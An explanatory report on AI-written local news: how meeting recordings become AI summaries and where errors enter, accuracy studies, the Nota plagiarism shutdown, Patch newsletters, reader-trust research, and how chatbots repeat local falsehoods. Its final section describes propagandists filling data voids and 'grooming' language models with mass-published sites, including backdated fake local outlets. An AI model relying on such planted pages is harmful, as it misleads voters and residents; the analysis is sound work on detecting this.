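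A wrong summary can also be worse than no coverage, as Prism's flood story was in Gallup. The argument for summaries therefore depends on how often the software makes mistakes and whether anyone catches them.

### From a recording to a news item

Suppose a five-member county commission is deciding whether to spend $50,000 on a gate at a low-water crossing. Commissioner Hall moves to postpone the purchase until next year's budget, and the motion passes 3–2.

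| Step | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The county posts the whole meeting | The clerk's microphone is off during the vote |
| Transcript | Software turns speech into text and labels the speakers | "$50,000" becomes "$15,000", or Hall's words go to a colleague |
| Summary | A model writes that the commission postponed the gate, 3–2 | It writes that the commission approved the gate, 3–2 |
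| Human review | An editor plays the vote and compares | An editor checks only the names and numbers, which are right |
| Publication | Residents get the item with a link to the video | The item stays up unchanged after the commission reverses itself |

Even the recording can be hard to find. Martin and Venugopal searched city websites as well as YouTube because YouTube alone would have severely limited their coverage. Their smallest city has about 31,000 residents, so their data leave out the small towns where a summary might be most useful.

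Identifying speakers in the transcripts is a particular problem. Research assistants named 1,300 speakers in 62 of the Californian transcripts, and a language model did the same. Where both found a name, the surnames matched 74% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the model gave a real name to the wrong speaker. The assistants also worked from the text, so some of the mistakes may be theirs. Locunity gives its software a list of speakers beforehand, but Langer reports that the software still attributes about one in ten quotations to the wrong person before an editor checks them.

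Votes seem to be easier for the model to report. In seven meetings that Martin and Venugopal checked by hand, its vote tallies were highly accurate. But it often omitted or merged items from the consent calendar, a batch of supposedly routine business that a council approves in one vote. If the commission had postponed the gate through the consent calendar, residents might never have read about it.

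Some publishers review AI reports more thoroughly than others. At Inside Arlington, a Massachusetts site, co-founder David Trilling checked AI summaries for errors. Coastside News, a Californian publisher that uses Locunity's reports, mostly checks the spelling of names and relies on readers who attended the meetings to correct the rest. Its chief executive, Rich Klein, told Langer that one of several dozen reports had contained a substantive error. However, Klein has invested in Locunity, and his count can include only the errors somebody noticed. A spelling check would not catch the false report about the gate, since every name and number in it could be correct.

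Playing the recording of the vote would reveal the error, and takes a minute if the summary links to the right moment. Civic Sunlight, which sends AI newsletters about meetings to residents of about twenty towns, includes such links.

Errors can also occur at publication. In June 2026 an AI meeting-news service published Citizen Portal's *Audit of draft article and meeting materials* (2026), the software's own list of problems with a draft, as a news item for Chattanooga, Tennessee. Some services have a procedure for handling mistakes. Open Council Network, which summarises British council meetings, takes error reports by email and changes its prompts when it finds a pattern of errors.

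### Tests of meeting summaries

In CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, describes a test of AI meeting summaries. Her team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro the transcripts and minutes of council and other local government meetings in Cleveland; Long Beach, New York; and Clayton County, Georgia. They used three prompts for summaries of about 200 words and three for summaries of about 500. Because the answers vary, they ran each prompt five times in each tool, producing 120 summaries per meeting, and compared these with summaries written by people.

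Every tool except Gemini wrote better 200-word summaries than the people did, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The simplest prompt, "Give me a short summary of this document", produced the most accurate results. The 500-word AI summaries included only about half the facts in the human versions and had more hallucinations. The human summaries took three to four hours each, and the AI summaries took about a minute. Schellmann recommends against publishing the long AI summaries.

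ChatGPT-4o got fewer than 1% of its facts wrong, so leaving facts out was the larger problem. The comparison may exaggerate the omissions somewhat, because two people summarising a three-hour meeting would not choose all the same facts, and a model could be marked down for choosing different true ones.

Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, tested newer models for Cisco, which makes the Webex meeting software. They used 114 meetings, including 34 city council meetings. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a reference list of what had happened in each meeting, with about 30 items for a typical council meeting, and then judged the summaries against that list.

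| Model, council meetings only | Statements judged accurate | Reference items covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 90% |

The newer models left out less, but they were no more accurate. GPT-5.1 missed about three items in 30, against seven for GPT-4.1 mini.

The accuracy figures look much worse than Schellmann's, but a judge could mark down a true statement because the reference list lacked it, and no person had reviewed the council lists. The figures therefore don't mean that three statements in ten were false. Across all the meetings, the two judges' accuracy scores for the same summary differed by 11 to 14 percentage points on average. Wizwand's *Meeting claim evaluation* (2026), a page of benchmark results, lists GPT-5.4 at 75% for accuracy and 87% for coverage in a follow-up that used the council meetings and 22 private ones.

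The better models released since then probably omit less. But both tests began with finished text, so they don't measure errors from recording or transcription.

### Nota News

In September 2025, Nota, which sells AI tools to newsrooms, announced 11 sites for counties it considered underserved, from California to Georgia. In its press release, Nota promised daily coverage of government, schools and sports in English and Spanish, "overseen by Nota's editorial team", according to Poynter (2026). The articles were supposed to come from public material such as press releases and council videos.

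Axios' *AI-powered news sites launch in Henrico and Chesterfield* (2026) describes a dashboard that collected records, permits, press releases and wire stories, then suggested articles and ranked them by predicted engagement. A story about a postponed crossing gate would probably have ranked low.

Josh Brandau, Nota's chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that one editor would soon be able to oversee ten or more communities. In practice, two part-time editors ran all 11 sites. Isabella Rolz, the editorial director, handled six, and Jorge Rodriguez, a science and environment journalist in Guatemala, handled the other five, including those for Henrico and Chesterfield counties in Virginia.

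Rodriguez told Poynter that the goal was 10 to 15 stories a day, which he could not reach by ordinary reporting. He searched Google for the county, ran local outlets' articles through Nota's tools, looked over the results and published them under his own name. Dulce Ramos, who worked on the sites until December, used the method Nota had promised. She listened to board meetings on YouTube, took material only from official websites and public images, and produced 10 to 15 stories a week.

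The two may have worked different hours, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the promised method was workable and the quota was not. Brandau had told the Wall Street Journal that a story cost less than $10. Rodriguez was earning $30 an hour by the end, so $10 would pay for 20 minutes of his time. Watching a three-hour meeting once to check the software's account of it would cost $90.

Poynter found more than 70 stories, dating back to October, that used the work of at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets without credit. Some of those outlets belonged to Nota's customers. Nobody has published the total number of stories on the sites, so it isn't clear what share was copied.

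The copying also introduced errors. In March 2026 Nota reported that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care, which it had done two years earlier. The source was a television station's story from February 2024. Prism's worst errors of this kind seem to have come from social media, but Nota's error came from a professional report that was out of date. In an article about a library event, Georgia O'Keeffe became "Ga. O'Keeffe", presumably because software abbreviated her first name as if it were the state.

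The sites closed within days of the first questions, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026). Tom Lappas, the publisher of the Henrico Citizen, had accused Nota of stealing his paper's stories and photographs. Axios asked Nota about this on March 27, and the company removed the work that day. On March 30, after Axios published its first report, Nota dismissed Rodriguez and took down his five sites. It took down Rolz's six the next day. Brandau called the closure a pause at the start of an interview with Poynter, but said half an hour later that the sites would not return.

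Brandau blamed contractors for ignoring a rule to use only primary sources, though he had earlier told Axios that staff fact-checked every story. Rodriguez (2026) apologised in a public statement and accepted responsibility, but wrote that there had been no clear guidelines and no editors overseeing the work. Rodriguez's account is more convincing, because 41 of the copied stories carried the byline of Rolz, the editorial director. She declined to comment.

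The press release had listed all 11 addresses, and one site had a page asking readers for $5 a month, but Brandau also told Poynter that the sites were experiments the public was never meant to see. He may be right that hardly anyone read them. He put the audience at "maybe three, six, nine views" per story. Officials in Henrico and Chesterfield had not heard of the sites until Axios called, so the sites had none of the value a newspaper may have in making officials worry about what it will report.

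*The Boston Globe ends its use of the AI tool Nota* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the Globe stopped using Nota's software after the investigation. A commentary on the case, *An AI company set out to fix news deserts*, argues that the copying was inevitable because software can't supply context that nobody has written. Ramos's work suggests that it was avoidable for plain accounts of meetings. The commentary's argument is stronger for stories like Dina Weinstein's in the Citizen about a Mexican bakery. Weinstein visited the shop, interviewed the staff in Spanish and tasted the cake, and Nota copied nearly all of her story.

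Axios found that several of Nota's counties weren't news deserts by Medill's definition. In an actual news desert, Rodriguez would have found fewer local articles to copy, and he might have turned to old stories and social media posts to meet the same quota.

### Patch's newsletters and AI rewriting desks

Patch promises less than Nota did. Its product manager, Mike Carraggi, said that in places without a reporter, Patch is a platform and not a publisher. In March 2025 he told GBH News that Patch had grown from 1,200 communities to more than 7,000 "in a matter of months" without adding staff. The number of communities has roughly doubled since.

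Patch's newsletters combine links to other outlets with event listings, weather and posts from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (Liz Skalka, CJR, 2026) describes an issue for Frederick, Maryland, that led with the public meeting of an obscure domestic violence panel and had nothing from the town's own newspaper, which publishes six days a week. Patch's chief executive, Warren St. John, said that a few times a week somebody complains about news from the wrong Springfield. That is few complaints for nearly a million subscribers, but most people who see such a mistake probably don't report it.

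Patch can reasonably argue that some coverage is better than none. It had tried newsletters put together by people, on a much smaller scale, but ended them in 2023 because they weren't viable. For many towns, the choice was between an automated newsletter and no newsletter. But St. John said that Patch tries to avoid niche or divisive subjects such as local politics, so residents would hear about the Greek food festival but probably not about the gate.

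Other publishers have kept their reporters and let AI do the writing. Newspapers used to have rewrite desks, where office staff wrote stories from facts that reporters phoned in. At Cleveland's Plain Dealer, "AI rewrite specialists" now do this, and some reporters hardly write at all, according to CJR. Gannett, the country's largest newspaper publisher, uses a tool called Espresso to turn community announcements into articles for papers near Boston. A note under each article states that journalists took part in every step.

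A Cleveland reporter who attended the commission meeting could tell at once that the gate had not been approved, which neither of Nota's editors could have done from another outlet's article. That advantage disappears if the reporter doesn't read the finished story closely. Writing is also a check, because people often discover what they forgot to ask while putting a story together. Whether residents gain anything depends on how reporters use the time they save, since an editor could ask for another phone call on each story or for twice as many stories.

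### Paying residents to attend

City Bureau, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, runs the Documenters programme, which trains residents and pays them to take notes at public meetings. Newsrooms use the notes as the basis for local news. The programme has spread to other cities, and The LA Local (2026) reports that the Los Angeles branch has trained and paid more than 100 people.

Suppose a Documenter earns $20 an hour and spends four hours on each meeting. Covering three boards that each meet twice a month would cost $5,760 a year, not counting training and editing. That is 14 times the cost of the automated edition in the earlier example, but less than a tenth of the cost of a reporter.

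For that money, a town gets someone who can notice that most of the audience works for the developer, or ask the clerk what an item means. It also gets residents who know how their council works. But a Documenter who only takes notes won't uncover a false invoice, and a programme that needs many willing residents may be harder to run in a rural county than in Chicago.

*Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* describes a chatbot trained on Documenters' notes and argues that AI in local news should draw attention to residents' concerns and observations, not replace people for efficiency. City Bureau takes a similar view in *AI is increasingly shaping local journalism*, putting trust ahead of the volume or speed of what it publishes.

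### What the record leaves out

With a good summary of public records, residents can again learn what the council decided, how each member voted and when the next hearing is.

Officials write the agenda, the staff reports and the minutes, and they can settle things before the meeting starts. Martin and Venugopal found that most council votes in California were unanimous. Many were probably routine, but a deal made in private beforehand would look the same in a transcript. The members of the public who speak are older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than registered voters as a whole, so an accurate summary of public comment can still mislead readers about what the town wants.

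The record also may not show who benefits. Suppose the commission postpones the gate and spends the money on repaving a road, and a commissioner's brother is selling land beside it. Software could search property records and campaign donations for matching names, which would improve on a plain summary, but it would not find a business interest that nobody had written down.

A summary also cannot establish whether the record is true. If the county engineer told the commission that the crossing had flooded only once in ten years, a perfect summary would repeat that. To check the claim, somebody would have to ask the people who live beside the crossing.

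Supporters reply that summaries can help reporters choose which of these meetings to look into. Hearst's newspapers use a tool called Assembly this way. O'Rourke, in *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*, reports that Assembly transcribed 13,119 hours of meetings in a year and that journalists had it generate more than 1,500 summaries, which they used as a rough guide before reading the transcripts. Hearst's San Francisco Chronicle covers a region with nine counties and more than 100 municipalities, and the tool also searches meetings there for keywords.

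Alerting reporters is probably the safest use of AI summaries, because a false summary wastes a few minutes of a reporter's time and doesn't necessarily mislead the town. Omissions are more serious, since a reporter who gets no alert about the consent calendar has no reason to open the transcript. The figures also don't show how many stories came from those hours.

In a county with no reporters, the software can alert only residents and other subscribers. Locunity lets publishers in its area use its service for free, but most of its paying customers are advocacy groups, because small newsrooms have little money. It works for labour unions and for the companies they negotiate with. When the gate comes back to the commission, only people who can afford the alert may know in advance.

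## What readers notice, trust and learn

A summary of a council vote helps residents only if they see it, believe it and remember it, and a false report does harm under much the same conditions. Most research on readers covers older imitation news sites or AI-written news in general, so applying it to an AI newsletter in a county with no reporters takes some care.

### Where people in news deserts get their news

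The polling firm Qualtrics surveyed 1,000 Americans for the Medill Local News Initiative between July 22 and August 8, 2025. Half of them lived in news deserts and half in counties with plenty of news outlets. MediaPost's *Starved For News* reports that 42% of people in the news deserts relied on social media groups or pages, 41% on local television, 35% on search engines, 33% on friends and family, 30% on influencers, 25% on local radio or podcasts, and 23% on digital-only local news sites.

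Among people in news deserts who follow the news daily, 51% said they got local news from sources other than journalists, such as Facebook groups and relatives. At most 500 people answered, so the sampling error is at least four percentage points either way. The data therefore don't support Medill's conclusion, quoted in beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*, that more people there relied on these sources than on news organisations "by a small margin".

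News deserts may not be unusual in relying on social media for local information. According to the American Communities Project's *How Americans consume news and bright spots in the local landscape*, 44% of all Americans say they learn more about their community from social media than from the news.

For many residents, the alternative to an AI newsletter is a neighbourhood Facebook group. The group has some advantages, since a member who lives beside the low-water crossing can see for herself that the road is flooded. But probably nobody in the group has read the county's budget, so an accurate AI summary of the commission's meeting would add something. If the software draws on the group's posts, as Prism's seemed to in Gallup, residents get their neighbours' rumours back as a news article, without the names that would help them judge the source.

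The survey also compared the two kinds of county.

| | News deserts | Counties with plenty of news |
|---|---|---|
| Trust local news | 46% | 59% |
| Subscribe or donate to a newspaper | 15% | 33% |
| Have spoken with a journalist in the past five years | 9% | 22% |
| Have acted on a community issue because of a news story | 20% | 34% |

These gaps are too large to be sampling error, but some of them follow almost directly from the definition of a news desert, since people without a local paper can't easily subscribe to one or act on its stories. The difference in trust is more interesting, although residents of a news desert may have been thinking of a television station two counties away.

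In a comment on the MediaPost article, Gordon Borrell of the research firm Borrell Associates objected that such studies overlook radio. He pointed to a news website covering Dunn County, North Dakota, and a radio network covering a dozen Nebraska counties classed as news deserts. Medill counts locally based outlets, and these two may be regional, but that distinction won't matter to a resident who hears about the school board on the radio.

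It is also puzzling that 23% relied on digital-only local news sites, because their counties supposedly have no local outlet. Some may have meant a site in the next county, and others an automated newsletter like Patch's, which Medill mostly leaves out of its count.

### Telling a real site from an imitation

Suppose an AI site reports that the county commission approved the gate at the crossing, when the commission had postponed it. Researchers could ask whether a resident recognises that no reporter wrote the story, whether she trusts the site, whether she believes the gate is coming, and whether she knows how her commissioner voted. These can vary independently, so she might know that software wrote the article and still believe it, or dismiss the site as unreliable and miss its accurate notice of the next hearing.

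Research on what readers notice began with the Metric Media network. Journalists had exposed the network's methods and funding, but little was known about how readers judged its sites. The Tow Center's *Reader perspectives on local partisan news sites* examined this in 2022. According to Digital Content Next's *Fake news sites impact readers and the entire industry* (2022), the researchers surveyed 90 people about their local news habits and had them assess the sites, to learn whether they inferred any bias and how the sites affected their trust in news. A sample of 90 is better suited to showing how people judge a site than to estimating how many people it would fool.

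Kevin DeLuca, the Yale political scientist who commented on the South Florida Standard, later led an experiment that showed participants both real local news sites and algorithmically generated ones. Some participants also received a tip sheet advising them to check bylines and look for information about the site. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert* reports that 46% of the people without the tip sheet preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 41% of those who had it.

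If people had picked a site at random, about 50% would have chosen the algorithmic one, so 46% suggests that the real newspapers had very little advantage. The effect of the tip sheet is less certain, because a five-point drop would be statistically significant only with about 760 people in each group, and the magazine gives no sample size.

The tip sheet led people to use its cues, but many of them still preferred the algorithmic site. The magazine suggests that convenience, familiarity and agreement with existing beliefs often matter more to readers than authenticity. It adds that pink slime sites generally don't need intrusive advertisements, because someone else funds the sites. That advantage would not apply to a site such as the fake Daily Tidings, which ran Google advertisements.

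Gallagher (2026) writes in *What is Pink Slime?*, a guide for parents, that the Yale researchers found people "often trust these fake local news sites more than real ones". The 46% figure doesn't show that, because it measures preference rather than trust, and more than half of the participants preferred the real site. The guide also quotes the researchers' point that such sites "don't necessarily fabricate" their stories, so a reader who picks one may get a true account of a road closure along with the political message.

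Tip sheets may become less useful as imitations improve. *Signs of Pink Slime News*, from the IDeaS Center at Carnegie Mellon University, tells readers to be suspicious of a site with no named reporters, no local staff on its "About" page, no paywall, or repeated headlines and stock images. The South Florida Standard invented its staff and the fake Daily Tidings stole bylines, so both would have passed the test for named reporters. A genuine nonprofit newsroom that is free to read would fail the paywall test. Emailing a reporter with a question about the story would work better, but few readers will do that for a routine story.

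DeLuca's experiment tested whole sites, and the magazine's description doesn't distinguish text written by language models from older text made with templates. Readers would probably find text from a current model harder to recognise, but the experiment doesn't measure how much harder.

### What a local name is worth

Americans trust local news more than national news, and that trust extends to outlets they have never heard of. *Can Americans' trust in local news be trusted?* (Peterson, Darr and colleagues) reports survey experiments in which people trusted an unfamiliar outlet more when its name contained a local cue. When people rated digital sources that covered their community, they trusted unreliable sources with a local focus more than high-quality sources without one.

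Assuming that a paper with a local name is local used to be fairly sensible, because anyone who paid to run a paper named after Roseburg probably had an office there. This shortcut works badly now that one person can publish hundreds of newsletters with local names.

A site can seem credible without posing as a newspaper. In *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, Darr (2023) showed people the same headline attributed to a fake newspaper, a fake website or a real television station. They rated the fake website about as credible as the station, and the fake newspaper lower. The test used a single headline, so it can't show how credible people would find the site after reading it for a month. Still, it suggests that readers can be open to a local newsletter that has no newspaper's history behind it.

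In an experiment with false news stories, *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that readers had less trust in articles with clickbait headlines or toxic language and more trust in articles that quoted an expert, whether or not the article was accurate. A language model can easily leave out the clickbait and invent an expert's quote, and a chatbot seems to have invented quotes from officials in Cody, Wyoming.

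Trusting an outlet is different from accepting what it reports. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* describes experiments in which researchers first asked people which news they would choose, then randomly assigned each person to read a story from a familiar source, the same story under an unfamiliar outlet's name, or nothing. People were far less willing to choose the unfamiliar outlet, but the story influenced the opinions of those who read it about as much under either name.

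So an unknown site's main difficulty may be getting people to read it. That protects readers somewhat when they choose their own news, but Facebook chooses what appears in their feeds, and Good Daily's newsletters tended to reach people who had never signed up. The experiments measured opinions on political issues, not whether people believed a false report about a town. Most of the evidence that people believe AI-written local news comes from incidents such as the one in Gallup, where people shared Prism's old robbery story. Some clearly believed it was new, but the number of shares doesn't show how many.

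### How many people see these sites

Few people visit pink slime sites, as far as browsing records show. In the Stanford study mentioned earlier, 3.7% of people saw at least one such site around the 2020 election and 36.4% saw a local news site, according to the Medill Local News Initiative. If the 3.7% rate held for all of the roughly 260 million US adults, nearly ten million saw a pink slime site, though perhaps only once and for a few seconds.

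Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (*An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*, 2024) tested whether people without a local paper visit pink slime sites more. They used anonymous county-level records from millions of people who browsed with Microsoft Edge in August and September 2021. For each county, they calculated how many of every million page requests went to pink slime sites, to national news and to "low-quality" sites, which fail basic standards of reporting and transparency.

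Pink slime sites got almost no traffic, and people in news deserts did not visit them more than people elsewhere did. After adjusting for differences such as income, education and politics, the researchers estimated slightly fewer visits in news deserts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The highest figure compatible with any of their three estimates is about one extra view per three million page requests.

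The results for low-quality sites were similar. In the typical news desert, 721 of every million requests went to these sites, compared with 1,461 in the typical county with two or more papers. The difference between the averages was much smaller and not statistically significant, so a few news deserts probably had very high figures. Greene and colleagues also found no sign that search engines or social media were more likely to send people in news deserts to low-quality sites.

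These results are good evidence against the idea that misinformation websites gain readers wherever a local paper closes. They do not show that people in news deserts are as well informed as people elsewhere. Greene and colleagues point out that people in two counties can read the same amount of poor material when only one county has a trusted paper to balance it. In one of their three estimates, people in news deserts also read significantly more national news, which contains little about their own county commission.

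The records predate ChatGPT by more than a year, and they cover desktop browsing, which is more common among older people. The lack of phone data is a serious gap for local news. In *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026), 67% of Chicago-area adults said they used their phones to get local news often or all the time.

Visit counts also miss people who see a story without opening it. Lepird (2024), in a thesis on pink slime sites, writes that the sites attract readers mainly with partisan articles, which people share on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Suppose each of the 250 shares of the Gallup robbery story appeared in the feeds of 40 people, with no overlap. The story would have appeared to 10,000 people, in a town of about 20,000. If one in 20 of them clicked, a perfect record of visits to Prism's site would show 500. The Edge data would include only the visitors who used that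 browser on a computer and had agreed to share their records.

Low traffic makes it unlikely that these sites have changed what Americans in general believe, but it is much weaker evidence about their effect on a single county in the week before an election. In a county with 10,000 adults, a site that reached 300 of them would barely register in national data, yet a school board election there could be decided by fewer than 300 votes.

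### What a label does to trust

People often say they dislike the idea of AI-written news. The Medill Local News Initiative's *The Medill survey 2025* (2025) covered 1,101 residents of the 14-county Chicago area. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted it in spring 2025. It found that 52% were uncomfortable with local news produced mostly by AI, while 47% approved of AI in a supporting role.

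The 2026 survey asked 1,223 adults in the Chicago area about specific uses of AI in news. They were widely uncomfortable with AI writing stories, creating images, choosing which stories to prioritise and personalising coverage. They even objected to AI summaries, and accepted little beyond help with spelling and grammar. Edgerly and Franklin regard the area as a microcosm of the country, but its residents have plenty of human reporting. People who rely on AI for all their news of the county commission might be more forgiving, or might have more reason to worry.

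*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviews 47 studies of how people judge news that comes, or seems to come, from AI. Most comparisons found no difference in credibility or trust between news attributed to AI and news attributed to journalists. Any difference usually depended on things such as the topic, the outlet and how much people already trusted news.

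Only ten of the studies tested disclosure, meaning a label, byline or note that tells readers about the AI. Most found no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. Readers were more likely to become sceptical if the label implied that a machine had done everything and didn't mention anyone responsible for the result.

The review should make publishers less certain that disclosing AI use will reduce readers' trust, but it doesn't show that labels are harmless. A small study can miss a real effect, and the review describes the pattern of results without combining them into a single estimate. One of the two authors did all the screening and coding.

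The surveys and the experiments may not conflict, because people in surveys give their opinion of a practice, while people in many experiments rate a single article, which may read well. A resident could find the item about the crossing gate believable and still think less of the paper for letting software write it.

Publishers therefore face a dilemma over disclosing their use of AI, even if the penalty is smaller than they fear. A paper that uses AI to summarise a meeting and checks the vote against the video may lose some trust in an accurate story if it tells readers so. It loses none by not telling them unless somebody finds out, and the newspaper audit found that most papers don't disclose. If only careful publishers label their AI articles, readers may also assume that reporters wrote the unlabelled ones, which helps the sites with invented staff.

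A plain "AI-generated" label also looks the same on accurate and inaccurate articles. Checkers in the same audit found no errors in most of the AI-generated articles they examined. A reader who trusted all of them less because of a label would be more cautious about the false claims but would also doubt many true ones.

A more useful note on the gate story might tell readers that software wrote it from the meeting video, that a named editor had watched the vote, and where the vote appears in the recording. Readers would then have somebody to complain to and a way to check the story. The review's findings suggest that such a note might also reduce trust less than a bare label does, though few studies have tested this. But a publisher can print the note without doing the checking, and Nota's promise of editorial oversight was worth very little.

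### What residents know

None of these studies measured what residents knew about their town before and after an AI outlet arrived. Licenji and Hoxha excluded research that did not measure trust or credibility, so their review would have left out any study that tested only knowledge. Earlier research found that voters knew less about House elections where local coverage was thin, but that does not mean that any additional text, whatever its source, would make them better informed.

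The closest evidence on AI comes from the small trial in Ann Arbor and Seattle, but residents there answered the question about council procedure right after the researchers gave them the search tool. People may overlook a newsletter among their other email, and those who read it may remember little of it by election day.

People may not want local news even when it is good and free. In *Unsubscribed and undemanding*, Hopkins and Gorton (2024) ran a field experiment encouraging 5,059 Pennsylvania residents to read the state's leading newspapers. They offered free online subscriptions to 2,529 of them, but few accepted, and the experiment had minimal effects. An AI newsletter that is free to produce and read would face the same lack of demand.

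This also makes the effect on a whole town hard to measure. Patch averages about 70 subscribers per community. In a town with 10,000 adults, that is 0.7%. If every subscriber learned who chairs the council, the share of adults who know would rise by less than one percentage point, too little for a survey of 1,000 people to detect.

Researchers could instead work with people who want the newsletter. A publisher entering new towns could randomly assign half of those who sign up to a six-month waiting list. The researchers would then ask everybody who chairs the commission, how it voted on the gate, and when it meets next. With about 350 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 30% to 40%. That would take ten communities of Patch's average size. The results would apply only to people who sign up, who are probably more interested in local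 government than their neighbours.

Some of the questions should cover events that the newsletter got wrong. If it had wrongly reported that the commission approved the gate, its readers might do worse on that question than people on the waiting list but better on the others, which a single average score would not show.

Asking people whether they feel well informed would not be enough to find out what they know. Metzger, who led the news desert survey, told MediaPost that residents may feel part of a close-knit community "that knows what's going on" while lacking an outside source of information about the people in power. A daily newsletter full of festivals and weather could strengthen that feeling without reporting how the commission voted.

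## How search engines, chatbots and writers repeat local falsehoods

A resident who never opens an AI newsletter may still read what it published, because chatbots and human writers use such sites as sources. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots and 60% read AI-generated summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation.

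### How a chatbot answers a local question

When a resident asks a chatbot whether the county has approved a gate at the low-water crossing, the software usually turns the question into a web search, selects some of the results, and passes their text to a language model, which writes an answer and cites the pages. The *Synthetic Sources?* audit put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 91% of the answers cited sources, with an average of nine each. The rest cited none, so the model may have relied on its training data, which would not include a commission meeting held last week.

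When chatbots answer questions about fresh news, most of their mistakes happen during the search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, most of them less than a day old. Four of the six got more than 90% right. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong page or no relevant page. When it found the right one, it almost always extracted the correct answer.

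So a chatbot could summarise an article accurately and still mislead the resident if the article was about a different crossing or an earlier vote. The risk is probably higher for a small town than these scores suggest, because the BBC is unusually easy for search software to find. The chatbots' accuracy also fell by 16% to 17% on average when they had to answer without a list of options.

Accuracy also dropped, to between 19% and 70%, when the researchers slipped a small false detail into their questions. The weakest chatbot based its answer on the false detail 64% of the time. A resident who had read a mistaken AI summary might well ask a question with this kind of error in it, such as "Why did the county approve the gate?"

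### When only one page exists

A data void is a search topic with so little reliable text that whatever is published fills the results. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that search the web.

A chatbot is more likely to repeat an error when it relies on one source. Suppose one report in ten gets the gate vote backwards. A chatbot that finds a single report will give the wrong answer about 10% of the time, with no sign that anything is wrong. If it finds three independent reports and follows the majority, it will be wrong 2.8% of the time, and the reports will disagree in about a quarter of cases, which is a reason to look further. But if two of the three are rewrites of the first, the error rate goes back to 10%, and the three citations make the answer look better supported than it is.

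Most of the evidence on data voids comes from tests of Russian propaganda. NewsGuard's *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* describes an early test, from 2024, using false stories from the 167 Russian-run sites that imitated American local papers, with names such as the Boston Times and the Flagstaff Post. For each of 19 stories, NewsGuard gave ten chatbots a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumed the story was true, and a prompt openly designed to produce disinformation. Of the 570 answers, 152 stated the false story as fact and 29 repeated it with a caution, for a combined 31.75%.

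That figure overstates what an ordinary reader would have seen, because a third of the prompts were written as if by a propagandist. The stories also weren't very local. Several alleged corruption by Ukraine's president, which a resident of Flagstaff could have checked against many other sources.

NewsGuard ran a similar test in March 2025 with 15 false stories from Pravda, another pro-Russian network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers and debunked them in 48.22%, infoDOCKET (2025) reports. Pravda republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 sites, roughly 40 of which have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard attributed the repetition to the network "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to absorb.

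Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025, they ran their own test, putting 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly and collecting 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site.

Those 34 citations all came from narrow prompts. NewsGuard's own wording produced 14, and prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories produced 20. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none, although an even spread would have given them about eight. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites when they can find little else.

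This is fairly good evidence against the idea that propaganda had corrupted the models in training, but much weaker evidence against deliberate planting. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard argues in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that propagandists exploit gaps in online information. An operator who looked for an empty topic and filled it would produce exactly the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found, and they acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose.

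Alyukov and colleagues say people are unlikely to meet such falsehoods in normal use, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic. But in a county without a newspaper, nearly every question about the county commission fits that description. The test used claims about biological laboratories, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots get county business wrong.

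Waldman (2025), of Rebuild Local News, argues that AI companies should pay to revive local reporting because their products depend on it. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but better search engines cannot find an accurate account of a meeting if nobody has written one.

### Imitation news in the 2026 elections

The NPR investigation mentioned earlier, which Huo published on October 30, 2026, found that ChatGPT was picking up sites of unknown origin that posed as local news in key House races and favoured Democratic candidates. House races suit this tactic because a district can include several counties with few reporters, and a page that names both the candidate and the place may have little competition. A chatbot's answer also leaves out some signs that might have made a reader suspicious, such as an empty "About" page. The finding doesn't establish how many voters asked ChatGPT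 about these races or changed their minds because of its answers.

Republicans have similar sites. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified at least six, including Ohio Pulse and Iowa Voice, that One Nation, a Republican-aligned nonprofit, runs in states with important Senate races. Popular Information traced them through disclosures in their Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which show that the sites exist but not that chatbots use them. The operators of the Alaska Navigator registered its web address on March 20, 2026, but the site has an article dated January. According to the site's source code, they added it with FakerPress, a tool for filling websites with dummy content. Retrieval software that judged the site's age by its oldest article would therefore overestimate it.

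Other evidence, including the 2021 browsing records, suggests that imitation sites struggle to reach readers. The founder of the South Florida Standard also found search engines hard to manipulate, but he was trying to push existing pages out of the results, which is harder than publishing the first page on a subject.

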